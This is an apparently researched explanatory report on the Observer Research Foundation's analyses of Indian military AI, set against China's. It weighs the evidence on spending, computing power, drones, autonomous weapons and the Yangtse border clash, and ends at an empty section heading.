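# The Observer Research Foundation on Indian military AI and the gap with China

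## The think tank, the border dispute and the two militaries

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi that works on foreign policy, security, economics and technology. Since at least 2016 its authors have written about what India's armed forces could do with artificial intelligence (AI), how far they trail China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) in it, and what rules should apply to weapons that pick their own targets. In a review of Indian writing on military AI, the Oslo peace research institute PRIO names ORF alongside the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses and the Centre for Land Warfare Studies.

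### ORF and its writers

ORF says it began in 1990, when India was starting to open its economy, and that its first task was to bring economists and policymakers together on an agenda for reform. It calls its research non-partisan and independent. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019) gives a more commercial background. Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, wanted his own newspaper after the *Indian Express* accused his company of manipulating its share price and evading duties. His *Observer of Business and Politics* began printing in December 1989, and within months he put an editor he trusted, R.K. Mishra, in charge. ORF shares the paper's name. One of its founder members, Baljit Kapoor, joined the Observer newspaper group as a senior vice-president in late 1989, according to ORF's list of trustees.

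Reliance still pays for much of ORF's work. For the year to March 2025, ORF declared domestic contributions totalling about Rs 370 million, of which Reliance gave Rs 225 million in core funding and general grants. ORF separately declared roughly Rs 185 million in foreign contributions, with the Gates Foundation as the largest donor, so Reliance supplied about two-fifths of the combined total. B. Srinivasan, chief of staff in the Reliance chairman's office, and Jagannatha Kumar, who runs the Reliance Foundation, are both ORF trustees, and Kumar is also ORF's honorary treasurer.

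Arms companies also donate to ORF, in smaller amounts. Lockheed Martin's Indian subsidiary appears in the domestic donor lists in every calendar year from 2017 to 2025. The American drone maker General Atomics gave about Rs 5.5 million in December 2020 and Rs 10.3 million in 2023. (China's Huawei appears once, with Rs 1 million in late 2016.) ORF does not match donors to publications, so these donations do not show that a company paid for a particular paper. But General Atomics' donations are relevant when an ORF author argues for buying drones.

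ORF's main tie to the government is the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly conference on geopolitics that it organises with India's Ministry of External Affairs. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, put attendance in March 2026 at over 3,000 people from 120 countries. A press release from the High Commission of India, Colombo, *Raisina Dialogue 2026* (2026), called it India's flagship conference and announced that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would open it. ORF's president, Samir Saran, also heads the body that administers the conference. The ministry also gave ORF about Rs 15.5 million in project funding in the year to March 2025.

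None of this gives ORF an official position on military AI. Its commentaries carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's own, and its authors disagree with one another. Its special reports and occasional papers run to dozens of pages with notes, while pieces in the "Expert Speak" series are closer to newspaper columns, so the two deserve different weight as evidence.

Six writers matter most here. Kartik Bommakanti is a senior fellow in the Strategic Studies Programme, described by ORF as a specialist in military space issues who also works on emerging technologies. Manoj Joshi, a distinguished fellow, spent three decades in newspapers and, according to ORF, sat on a government task force on reforming the security apparatus. Antara Vats, a former junior fellow, wrote the AI section of an April 2023 special report, Bommakanti, Yogesh Joshi and colleagues (2023), *Emerging Technologies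 and India's Defence Preparedness*. Yogesh Joshi, an outside co-author, wrote the section on drones and autonomous weapons. He was then at the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore and now directs the India Center at the University of Central Florida (UCF).

The other two have left ORF. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan worked in India's National Security Council Secretariat before directing ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, and is now a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Trisha Ray was a fellow at the same centre and wrote on AI governance. According to ORF's profile, Ray is now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

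### Why China is the yardstick

Of India's two hostile neighbours, China and Pakistan, only China sets the technological standard. In the report by Bommakanti and colleagues, Vats found that Pakistan had made few AI investments of its own and that China was training Pakistani military personnel in AI. Comparing India with Pakistan would therefore miss the source of the problem, which is China.

India and China fought a war over their Himalayan boundary in 1962 and have never settled it. An unmarked line, the Line of Actual Control (LAC), separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory. The two governments disagree about where it runs, so a patrol that one army considers routine can look like an intrusion to the other. In 2017 the two forces faced each other for 73 days at Doklam, near the point where India, China and Bhutan meet, but nobody was killed. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts,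 describes soldiers there forming human chains to stare each other down.

In June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Galwan Valley in Ladakh, at the western end of the Line of Actual Control (LAC), after a series of encounters that had begun in April. Twenty Indian soldiers died. Shibani Mehta (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the Chinese dead at five or more, while Crisis Group puts them at four or more. In Yogesh Joshi's view, the Chinese build-up exposed gaps in India's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) along the LAC, and those gaps were still there in 2023.

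A later incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether AI has begun to fill these gaps. In December 2022 Chinese troops tried to push into the Yangtse sector of Arunachal Pradesh, the Indian-held state at the eastern end of the line. Yogesh Joshi wrote the following spring that only American technical means, and intelligence from the Pentagon, had allowed the Indian Army to stop them. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Manoj Joshi, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, the chief of India's Strategic Forces Command, said at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the Army had used AI predictive tools to counter the attempt. Both accounts could be true, since predictive software needs data and some of it may have been American. But Rana was speaking at an event where the Army was showing off its AI, and Manoj Joshi gives no second source.

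Friction on the border has continued since. In October 2024 India announced an agreement on patrolling that would lead to disengagement in the dispute that began in 2020, according to the Wikipedia entry *Line of Actual Control*. Two years later the friction was in the east, and corps commanders held nearly ten days of talks in November to ease tension before winter, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026). India's foreign ministry had complained in October that the border "gets disturbed" when Chinese forces depart from established patrolling patterns, according to IANS's *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently* (2026). On 26 November China's defence ministry called the situation "generally stable" and repeated in the same briefing that it does not recognise Arunachal Pradesh, according to Li's *China-India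 border situation 'remains generally stable'* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

### The PLA's three stages

Much of the ORF writing borrows its vocabulary from the PLA, which divides its modernisation into three stages. A *mechanised* force, such as a tank column, fights with engines and armour. In 2021 General M.M. Naravane, then India's army chief, predicted that these large platforms would become "relatively less significant".

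An *informationised* force links such platforms, so that a sensor in one place can guide a weapon in another. One example is China's planned Space-Ground Integrated Information Network, to which Bommakanti and his co-author Shimona Mohan devote their section of the 2023 report. As they describe the plan, six satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would form a backbone. These would link to some 120 spacecraft in low orbit, and possibly to others in between, which would connect them to moving units on the ground. The network would give commanders a picture of the battlefield, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

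In the third stage, *intelligentised* warfare, AI takes on part of that work and is used across weapons, command and intelligence. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, gives the example of software that would search an enemy's network of forces for weak points and recommend a package of precision strikes against them. This is a PLA concept, not a fielded weapon. Each stage also builds on the earlier ones, because such software is useless without a network to supply its data, and the strikes still require missiles.

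Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian technology, firms and universities into military development. Takshashila cites university-linked researchers who built military language models on DeepSeek, a Chinese commercial AI model. Their systems take in material from open sources, intercepted signals, imagery and human informants, and produce finished intelligence reports and early warnings for commanders. Building on a company's existing model is faster for the army than training one from scratch.

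Vats sees this as the difference between China and India. She judged the two countries' military uses of AI to be similar in kind, but found China well ahead in the speed, volume and variety of adoption. She credited China's talent pool, its data and the collaboration between its industry and universities. Takshashila is more sceptical about what the PLA has gained. It finds a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects, and observes that PLA writers often treat AI as a quick way to make up for their army's lack of combat experience. Some Chinese military scholars also have doubts. Wang Ronghui, formerly of the PLA's academy for armoured forces, argues that winning still depends on human initiative and creativity. An Indian planner who assumes the PLA can already do what its doctrine describes will overestimate it, though it is unclear by how much.

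### India's military AI bodies

India's official effort began in February 2018, when the defence ministry's Department of Defence Production set up an AI task force under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata group's holding company. The task force drew members from several sectors and delivered its report by June. That year the government also launched Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which gives grants and research support to start-ups, small firms, individual innovators and universities working on military technology. iDEX covers more than AI, but it matters because small companies make a good share of India's drones and software and had little access to defence procurement.

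The task force's recommendations led to two permanent bodies in February 2019. The Defence AI Council (DAIC), under the defence minister, gives guidance and steers policy. The Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) sits below it, and its chairman is the civil servant who heads the Department of Defence Production, which runs the state's arms factories. This arrangement clearly helps to get systems built, but it is less clear that it helps to judge whether the services need them. A separate AI roadmap for the state-owned defence companies followed in August 2019.

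The first public stocktaking was AI in Defence, an exhibition and symposium in July 2022 where Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched 75 products. Many were for watching the border. Vats lists a rail-mounted robot named Silent Sentry that detects people and recognises faces, a system for logging vehicles, and a wearable Mandarin translator that was still in development. Others had nothing to do with combat, such as software that predicts when an aircraft component will fail.

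The 75 systems may not all have been in use by troops. Vats reports that the ministry described them as use cases at an advanced stage of deployment, with about 100 more in early development. At the event itself, Lieutenant General Shantanu Dayal, then a deputy chief of the Army, called what the Army had done so far "very rudimentary or very basic". The ministry's later steps include an October 2024 framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. The systems had their first large operational trial in May 2025 during Operation Sindoor, India's operation against Pakistan.

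### From remotely flown drone to autonomous weapon

ORF's papers discuss four kinds of unmanned weapon, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is the remotely flown drone. A ground crew steers it, watches its cameras and, if it is armed, decides when to fire. India's Herons and Searchers are surveillance aircraft of this type. Yogesh Joshi points out that they lack satellite links, which limits how far from their operators they can work.

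A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself by hitting it. India owns two Israeli models, the Harpy and the Harop. The Harpy searches for radar transmissions and dives on the transmitter, so its operators choose the area and the type of target but don't have to choose the specific radar. The Harop also carries a camera that an operator can use to select the target.

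The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so nobody has to fly each one. The Indian Army displayed a swarm of 75 at its Army Day parade in 2021. In February 2023 it acquired its first offensive swarm system, which the Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies helped develop. According to Manoj Joshi, the system can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres into enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns, artillery positions and bunkers. It relies on edge computing, processing data on or near the drones, so they depend less on a distant server and on a radio link that an enemy could jam. Joshi does not say whether a person approves each strike.

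An autonomous weapon, which the United Nations calls a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), can select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. A single Harpy launched at a stretch of hillside arguably qualifies, while a swarm of drones does not if it must wait for an operator's permission to attack.

Yogesh Joshi divides autonomy into self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination, and counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it has the third. Yet he also writes that LAWS have so far appeared in battle largely as unmanned combat aircraft, and his findings about "autonomous weapons" are mostly about drones. Much of his evidence comes from drones of that sort used in Ukraine and in the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Many of these had a crew on the ground deciding when to fire, which puts them outside the UN usage.

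## How far India is behind: the assessments of 2020 and 2026

ORF's writers agree that India trails China in military AI, and two of them have tried to show how far. Bommakanti's *A.I. in the Chinese military* (2020) described Chinese doctrine and weapons at length, then compared the two countries' research spending and factories. Manoj Joshi's commentary of 27 February 2026 compared their numbers of advanced computer chips. Neither writer had a direct measure of military AI for both countries because, as Bommakanti noted, governments tend to withhold data on defence research.

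### Bommakanti's evidence in 2020

Bommakanti began with Chinese leaders' stated goals. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2017 to speed up work on military AI. A State Council plan from that July had set targets for AI in general: an advanced level by 2020, leadership in at least a few technologies by 2025 and global leadership by 2030. Chinese strategists hoped AI would shorten the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. An army that completes this cycle faster can hit a target before it moves. A group at the Army Command College in Nanjing was modelling commanders' personalities, hoping to build more realistic training scenarios.

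Bommakanti described China's GJ-11 stealth drone as already in service, with a combat radius of 1,000 kilometres and a ceiling of 18,000 metres. China was also converting old T-59 tanks to run without crews. The T-59's thin armour matters much less with nobody inside, so the army could load it with firepower and send it forward early in a war. Bommakanti acknowledged that the T-59 might only be a test bed for newer vehicles. Chinese designers were also planning two kinds of AI-guided cruise missile. One would need no further instructions after launch, while the other would let a commander change its course or call off the attack.

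This is good evidence of effort, but weaker evidence of what the PLA could do. A drone's range and ceiling don't show how much it can do without its operators. The material on cruise missiles came from 2016 press reports about weapons that did not yet exist. Bommakanti warned that his data were approximations and mostly stopped at 2018.

He also said China was held back by a shortage of good AI talent, poorly performing software platforms, and a lag behind the advanced industrial states in core algorithms and high-end chips. Chinese engineers admitted that they were struggling to build a combat vehicle that could identify targets and work well with people. The Party insists on "absolute leadership" of the PLA, and Bommakanti thought its habit of centralising decisions could undermine the use of AI in wartime. Commanders who have to wait for permission to act lose some of the time that AI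 saves in finding targets.

For India, Bommakanti recommended more money for basic science, a public body to promote AI across the economy, closer work between government and industry, and more defence research. The defence ministry had created the DAIC and DAIPA a year earlier, but he wanted something broader, including a research centre like Japan's. He wanted India to be selective and first decide which weapons and missions would benefit from AI. He also suggested working with Japan, which had long experience in robotics. In his view, *jugaad*, the Indian talent for cheap improvisation, would not be enough.

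Bommakanti's case for basic science fits poorly with his own evidence. By the estimates he used, China spent at most $290 million on basic civilian AI research in 2018, a small part of its total, and far more on applied and military work. He noted that this went against what professors at Tsinghua University were urging. India may well need better basic science for other reasons, but China's example does not show that it is the quickest way to military AI.

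### What research totals and factory robots measure

Bommakanti relied mainly on figures for whole economies to show the size of the gap. His table puts China's spending on research and development (R&D) at $409.2 billion and India's at $50.3 billion, and shows that China has about seven times as many researchers. The text calls the spending gap "roughly nine times", although the table's figures give a ratio of 8.1, a discrepancy that does not affect his conclusion. A bigger problem is that national R&D covers all of a country's research, including medicines and cars. China's lead in military AI could therefore be much larger or smaller than its lead in total R&D spending, depending on what each country spent the money on.

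Bommakanti nonetheless thought national R&D spending "may be the best indicator" of relative strength in AI, particularly in defence. He used the national figure because he found it hard to establish how much money went to the main Indian laboratory in the field, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. The laboratory belongs to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons-research body.

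The comparison of industrial robots is less directly related to warfare. China had installed 154,000 and India 4,800, a ratio of 32 to 1. Bommakanti argued that a strong manufacturing base helps a country spread AI across its industries, and said that manufacturing had not passed 18 per cent of India's GDP in thirty years. But he distinguished ordinary factory robots, which repeat set movements in a space arranged around them, from "cognitive" robots, which learn from what they perceive. The robot figures are probably better evidence of a country's ability to make drones and missiles in large numbers, which would matter a great deal in a long war, than of its ability in AI.

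He also reproduced a Boston Consulting Group table in which 85 per cent of Chinese participants counted as active in AI, against 51 per cent of American ones, and found it noteworthy that India "does not even figure". The table covers only seven countries, so India may be missing because nobody surveyed it.

### China's military AI spending and India's

One estimate in the 2020 paper concerns military AI directly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, put China's defence AI R&D in 2018 at between $300 million and $2.7 billion. Bommakanti printed this range in an appendix, but in his text he used the upper ends of CSET's figures. He wrote that China spent "almost" $8.5 billion on AI R&D of all kinds, though CSET had given a range starting at $2 billion, with a warning of "very low certainty". He also wrote that China spent nine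 times as much on defence AI as on basic AI research. Using the lower ends of the two ranges, it spent about three times as much.

The comparison uses India's military AI budget, but published figures for it differ by a factor of ten. The 2023 ORF report by Bommakanti, Yogesh Joshi and colleagues gives Rs 10 billion (1,000 crore) a year. Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), a defence minister's reply to parliament, gives Rs 1 billion.

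The larger figure was a proposal by the 2018 task force, which recommended Rs 10 billion a year for five years, according to another ministerial reply reported in Lokmat Times' *AI roadmap for defence PSUs* (2022). The Ministry of Defence's order of 8 February 2019, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), instead gave DAIPA Rs 1 billion a year for five years and directed each of the three service headquarters to set aside Rs 1 billion a year from its own budget for AI applications. The total was Rs 4 billion a year.

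The table below shows CSET's low and high estimates for China as multiples of each of these Indian figures, converted at about Rs 83 to the dollar.

| India's yearly figure | In dollars | China's multiple, low estimate | China's multiple, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rs 1 billion (DAIPA alone) | $12 million | 25 | 225 |
| Rs 4 billion (DAIPA and the three services) | $48 million | 6 | 56 |
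| Rs 10 billion (the task force's proposal) | $120 million | 2.5 | 23 |

These figures allow any answer from 2.5 to 225, a range too wide to help plan a budget. The middle row follows the ministry's order and is the best of the three. It also fits a 2023 report, cited by Fox News, in which the Delhi Policy Group, another New Delhi think tank, put India's AI spending at about $50 million a year and China's at more than 30 times that. The $50 million probably comes from the same order, since it is so close to the ministry's Rs 4 billion.

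Even the middle row compares unlike things. CSET estimated spending on research, whereas DAIPA's money also had to cover training, infrastructure and data preparation. But the order leaves out research that DRDO pays for itself. Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019) reports that DRDO's AI laboratory had a Rs 739 million project for analysing intercepted signals, approved before DAIPA existed. The services also may not have spent the money they were told to set aside.

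The order's five years have run out, but CLAWS, the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, was still citing Rs 1 billion a year in May 2026. The wider defence research budget has grown from about Rs 213 billion in 2022–23, according to a ministerial reply carried by the Indian tax news site TaxTMI, to Rs 291 billion in 2026–27, according to *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI* (Nanda, 2026). If the AI allocation has not changed, it has fallen to about a third of one per cent of that budget. More money may be coming, as *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub as Startups Hold Talks* (Kaur, 2026) reported in April that the ministry was talking to start-ups about a Rs 3 billion centre for defence AI.

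### Joshi's count of chips in 2026

Manoj Joshi's measure, the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), is more closely connected to modern AI because developers train and run large AI models on these chips. He wrote that the United States used millions of them and China hundreds of thousands, while India had around 38,000 and expected another 20,000 soon. "Hundreds of thousands" is imprecise, so China could have anywhere from about five times as many as India (at 200,000) to about 24 times as many (at 900,000).

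Joshi cautioned that the number of chips indicates how much computing a country can do and how fast, but not how good its AI is. Smaller models can often do as well as larger ones or better, and results also depend on data quality, the efficiency of the algorithms and how fast chips can access their memory. This caveat is sensible and especially relevant to military systems. For example, a program that recognises one type of tank in thermal images may gain more from good pictures of that tank than from another thousand GPUs.

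A more basic objection, which he did not raise, is that the 38,000 GPUs he presented as a measure of the AI available to India's military belong to a civilian programme. The government's Press Information Bureau gives the same number for the IndiaAI Mission, which a division of the electronics and information technology ministry runs. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with about Rs 104 billion over five years and an initial target of 10,000 GPUs. In an earlier release, the bureau said it expected researchers, students and developers to benefit first, at a subsidised price of under Rs 100 an hour. The comparison therefore sets one Indian public scheme against all the GPUs in China, and does not show how many either army can use.

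Civilian computing can still reach the armed forces through the companies that use it. In October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam signed an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, the headquarters that coordinates the three services. Sarvam will build applications for operations, training and decision support, and all three services will have access to the same underlying models, according to Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The agreement lasts five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). It looks like a modest Indian version of China's military-civil fusion, but it is a memorandum of understanding, and what it delivers will depend on the projects that follow.

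Large data centres also cannot meet every military need. CLAWS identifies computing power at the front as one of the Indian forces' main constraints, since units there, like the Army's drone swarm, cannot count on a link to distant servers. Adding GPUs to India's data centres would not help a patrol in Ladakh that cannot connect to them.

In 2020, Bommakanti called India's efforts "modest, if not outrightly negligible" beside China's. In 2026, Joshi found that India had made notable progress over the previous five years but remained clearly behind. The two assessments measured different things, so they don't establish a trend, and it is impossible to tell from either the robots or the GPUs whether the gap has narrowed.

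Total military spending allows a comparison over time. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, about 3.6 times India's $92.1 billion. China's spending had risen by 62 per cent in real terms since 2016 and India's by 39 per cent, so the ratio in 2016 was roughly 3.1. India's spending grew faster in 2025, by 8.9 per cent against China's 7.4, but SIPRI attributes part of India's increase to the conflict with Pakistan in May. India already spends a larger share of its smaller economy on the military, 2.3 per cent of GDP against an estimated 1.7 per cent for China, so matching China's share would not close the gap. These figures do not separate out spending on AI or measure how well either country spends its money.

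### Where India should compete

Joshi concluded that India could not realistically compete with China in every area of AI. In his view, India should choose "asymmetric" capabilities, which let a weaker side deter a stronger one without matching it weapon for weapon, and look for partners without giving up its independence. Bommakanti had also recommended selectivity in 2020, but as a matter of good planning, whereas Joshi considered it a necessity. Joshi also wrote that coming second in military technology was "simply not acceptable". This is compatible with being selective only if India can come first, or at least hold its own, in the areas it chooses, and he did not name those areas.

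Nanda, a strategic-affairs commentator outside ORF, accepts the same premise and is more specific. To stop the PLA from gaining an advantage in the speed and quality of its decisions, he would fund surveillance, cyber defence, electronic warfare, underwater detection, logistics and software that helps commanders decide. That is a long list for a country that is meant to be choosing priorities. On the LAC, he expects AI-assisted sensors and drones to let China keep up pressure with fewer visible troops, so India would need to combine satellite, drone, ground-sensor and patrol data fast enough to notice a build-up. Early detection seems a reasonable place to start, since a defender who sees an incursion early needs fewer AI systems than the attacker.

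How much India must do also depends on how much the PLA has achieved. Nanda, drawing on work by Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI, reports that the PLA is concentrating on decision support, target selection, tracking moving objects and jamming communications. The Takshashila Institution describes Chinese research on software that sorts radio signals and adjusts jamming as the enemy responds. But Nanda also says the PLA is held back by its chips, command culture, poor data and lack of testing in battle. Bommakanti had identified the first two limits six years earlier. Takshashila suspects that enthusiasm for AI may be hiding older weaknesses in training and in getting the services to fight together. Money does not seem to be the constraint. SIPRI notes that a campaign against corruption in PLA procurement brought down several senior officials in 2025 but had no visible effect on spending.

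By September 2023, Bommakanti had moved from comparing totals to studying a particular kind of war. *Beyond Cyber Fires and Ukraine* (Bommakanti, 2023) examined the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which combined cyber, electronic and space warfare. He argued that China would probably want a short campaign for limited territory. It might begin by jamming India's navigation satellites or feeding them false data, so that Indian missiles missed, and use AI to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it. This is more useful to a planner than a ratio of R&D budgets, because it identifies what India would have to protect. His main recommendation, that India build a single information-warfare service on the Chinese model, has aged less well because China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. The threat he described remains, since other parts of the PLA took over the force's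 tasks.

Selectivity also has a limit that Joshi did not discuss, because India cannot control which systems China uses against it. Nanda's most serious example is nuclear. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving an attack for India to retaliate. If AI helped China find Indian submarines and missile launchers, India would have to respond, even if it had not planned to compete in underwater detection.

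## Drones and military integration: the 2023 report and later papers

Money and chips help an army only if it can use what it buys. Bommakanti and colleagues examined this problem in their 2023 report. The report's most testable argument is in Yogesh Joshi's section on drones.

### Why drones alone would not beat China

Yogesh Joshi warned against technological determinism, in this case the belief that drones and similar weapons would change warfare altogether. Some Indian commanders leaned towards this belief. General Naravane, for example, had said in 2021 that technology itself was "emerging as a core capability".

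Yogesh Joshi accepted that unmanned weapons have advantages. They shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, and they don't get tired or confused. Losing one also puts a government under less pressure to retaliate than losing a pilot would.

He objected that drones had gained their reputation against enemies who were bad at stopping them. The United States used them against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, which could do almost nothing to counter them. Azerbaijan used them to great effect against Armenia in 2020 (he gives the year as 2021), but Armenia's air defences were decrepit, and its army neglected camouflage and combined-arms tactics, in which tanks, infantry and other arms protect one another. Russia made similar mistakes on the way to Kyiv in 2022, when its forces lacked short-range air defences and failed to win control of the air. He argued that even then Ukraine needed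 conventional weapons and tactics to halt the invasion.

India would face stronger air defences, and most of its armed drones are propeller-driven, so they are slower and less agile than fighter aircraft. The outcome of a war also depends on who controls territory and the people living there, and drones cannot control either. Yogesh Joshi concluded that drones strengthen an army's existing forces but do not replace them. His reasoning is sound, but he gave no evidence of how many air-defence systems China keeps near the LAC or how well they work against small drones.

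For strikes across the LAC, he recommended loitering munitions and swarms, aimed at Chinese air defences, supply bases and air-support systems. These weapons suit such targets despite the earlier warning about air defences, because they are cheap enough to lose and enough of them at once can saturate a defence that would easily shoot down one large drone. India would therefore need a great many of them, and a way to replace them during a war.

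He also wanted better surveillance drones than India's Herons and Searchers, which have low-quality radars and lack satellite links. In the same report, Bommakanti and Mohan proposed that India build a space network comparable to the one China plans, with many small, easily replaced satellites in low orbit, which would help with the lack of links.

The rest of Yogesh Joshi's advice was about organisation. None of the three services had a doctrine for using drones, and the Army had only recently moved its drones from the artillery to its aviation branch. Nobody had settled how to divide drones among the services or who would choose their targets. He called for a doctrine, which Turkey already has, and for joint institutions to train operators.

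### Vats's survey of AI in use

In the same report, Vats surveyed the forces' uses of AI apart from weapons, in surveillance, logistics and cyber operations. She gave the most examples for surveillance. One program identifies objects in drone footage, stores them in a database and looks for patterns in the enemy's operations. Others monitor several live feeds from the LAC, and from the Line of Control that divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and raise an alert when they detect suspicious movement. In logistics, AI helps to move soldiers and ammunition efficiently. For cyber operations, she described possible uses such as detecting intrusions and scanning for weaknesses, but named no Indian system.

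Vats found China well ahead in adopting AI and urged India to invest faster, but she did not explain how India could keep up on a much smaller defence budget. Her other recommendations are easier to act on. She wanted the services and ministries to work together on AI, and research to reduce false alarms and missed targets. Yogesh Joshi had already concluded from studying drones that the services should work together.

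### Ukraine and Operation Sindoor

Yogesh Joshi's description of drones in Ukraine as most useful for harassment "akin to guerrilla warfare" is now dated. Manoj Joshi reports that Ukraine attacked Russian forces in December 2024 using only ground and aerial robots. According to RNA Media's *How Army Is Turning AI Into Battlefield Game-Changer* (2026), Lieutenant General Rana said at the February 2026 AI summit that cheap autonomous drones in that war had often outperformed expensive, centralised systems. Russia had had nearly three years to correct its early mistakes by the time of the robot attack, so weak defences can't fully explain why drones still mattered.

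His conclusion that drones supplement other forces has held up better. Tarapore's 2026 chapter for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, cites Western analyses of Ukraine that warn against investing too heavily in drones. Drones are easier to counter than artillery, so an army that depends on them could lose much of its firepower once the enemy adapts.

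Operation Sindoor is further evidence that drones on their own achieve little against a working air defence, much as Yogesh Joshi had argued. In May 2025 India struck nine sites linked to terrorist groups in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days. Pakistan counterattacked mainly with small drones, and Tarapore finds that India's air defences, from short-range guns to long-range missiles, held them off without major losses. India used loitering munitions as part of a larger force that included Rafale fighters and BrahMos cruise missiles. India's greatest losses came from artillery fire across the Line of Control, which probably killed dozens of civilians.

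His claim about escalation was less accurate. Within days, India went from striking the nine sites to striking at least eleven Pakistani air bases. Both sides were also using missiles and crewed aircraft, so drones may not have caused the escalation, but they did not keep the fighting limited.

Manoj Joshi saw Sindoor as "significant validation" of the plans the Army had been carrying out since 2019. He cited Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems during the operation and said that AI tools had improved surveillance, intelligence and targeting. The tools included weather forecasting, a system for analysing electronic intelligence, and Trinetra, which combines operational and intelligence data into one picture for commanders. Sahni was judging his own department's work, and his account does not show how the operation would have gone without the software. Pant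 and Ankit K (2025) were more cautious in *The battlefield, change and the Indian armed forces*, pointing out that the fighting was largely in the air and did not require the three services to mobilise fully together.

A war with China would be harder. Pakistan uses a great deal of Chinese equipment, but the PLA has more of the same weapons and better versions of them, including air-to-air missiles with a longer range. Tarapore therefore rejects the view of some Indian commentators that Pakistan's losses were a sign of Chinese weakness. Even Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft on the first night, because India had chosen not to attack its air defences first and had underestimated the range of its missiles. According to press reports that Tarapore cites, secure datalinks that passed information from Pakistani sensors to Pakistani fighters also helped.

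The terrain would also be different, and Tarapore expects a Himalayan conflict to depend on which army controls the high ground. According to an Indian Army assessment, the PLA could withdraw 100 to 150 kilometres from the LAC and still bring its forces back within two to three hours, which India could not match. Tarapore worries that India is planning to fight Sindoor again. After the operation, the Army announced a drone platoon for every infantry battalion and rushed through emergency purchases of drones and air defences. Those may be good purchases, but four days of fighting Pakistan provide little evidence of what would work against China.

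### What India has done with the advice

India has made the most progress on buying drones. In June 2026 the government was preparing orders worth over $2 billion with domestic manufacturers, for delivery within 18 to 24 months, according to The New Indian Express' *Record USD 2 billion drone procurement to boost defence preparedness planned* (2026). *Rs 30,000 Crore IAF UAV Deal* (2026) reports that the ministry also had about ten bids that month for 87 long-range surveillance and strike drones, a project worth over Rs 300 billion. The forces wrote the specifications around surveillance of the borders with Pakistan and China, so the project directly addresses the ISR gap. In August the ministry asked industry for information on 2,715 drones to carry supplies to high-altitude posts, an early step well short of an order, according to Kumar's *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army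 Border Operations* (2026).

Pant and Ankit K expect the MQ-9B drones that India is buying from the United States to improve surveillance and precision strikes. General Atomics, which makes the drones, is an ORF donor, and Pant is an ORF vice president.

Doctrine has moved more slowly. Manish Kumar's (2025) issue brief for the Manohar Parrikar Institute lists six joint doctrines that the Integrated Defence Staff released that year. They cover cyberspace, special forces, multi-domain operations, and amphibious, airborne and heliborne operations. None is specifically about drones or autonomous weapons, although the multi-domain doctrine may cover them and the published versions leave out classified material. The military has made some progress on joint training, setting up a joint education corps in 2025.

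### Two accounts of the Yangtse clash

The clash at Yangtse in December 2022 could show whether India had begun to close its surveillance gap by itself. Yogesh Joshi credited American intelligence. US News had reported the same in March 2023, citing a source familiar with an intelligence review of the clash. Fox News quoted the source as saying that the Indian troops "were waiting" because the United States had given them everything they needed to prepare. Eastern Eye reported that the White House spokesman John Kirby would not confirm the report. The American account therefore seems to rest on anonymous sources.

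The Indian account comes from Rana, who commanded a corps in Arunachal Pradesh before taking over the Strategic Forces Command. He said that cheap, locally made AI software had picked up early signs of a Chinese build-up in a disputed sector, according to The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit*. RNA Media quotes him as saying, "we were able to predict the timing of their move". Neither outlet names Yangtse or gives a date. Manoj Joshi identified the incident as the December 2022 clash.

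The casualty reports fit that identification poorly. RNA Media reports that the warning led to "zero casualties" on the Indian side, but Fox News reports that nine Indian and 22 Chinese soldiers were injured on 9 December. Rana may have meant that nobody died, or may have been describing a different incident.

The American account has somewhat better support for Yangtse, since it at least names the clash. Neither account shows that India could have managed alone. Showing that would require knowing what data the software used and whether its warning came before the American one. It would also help to know how often the software had predicted Chinese moves that never came, because frequent false alarms would make a correct prediction less meaningful and lead commanders to ignore the warnings.

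### Separate services, separate data

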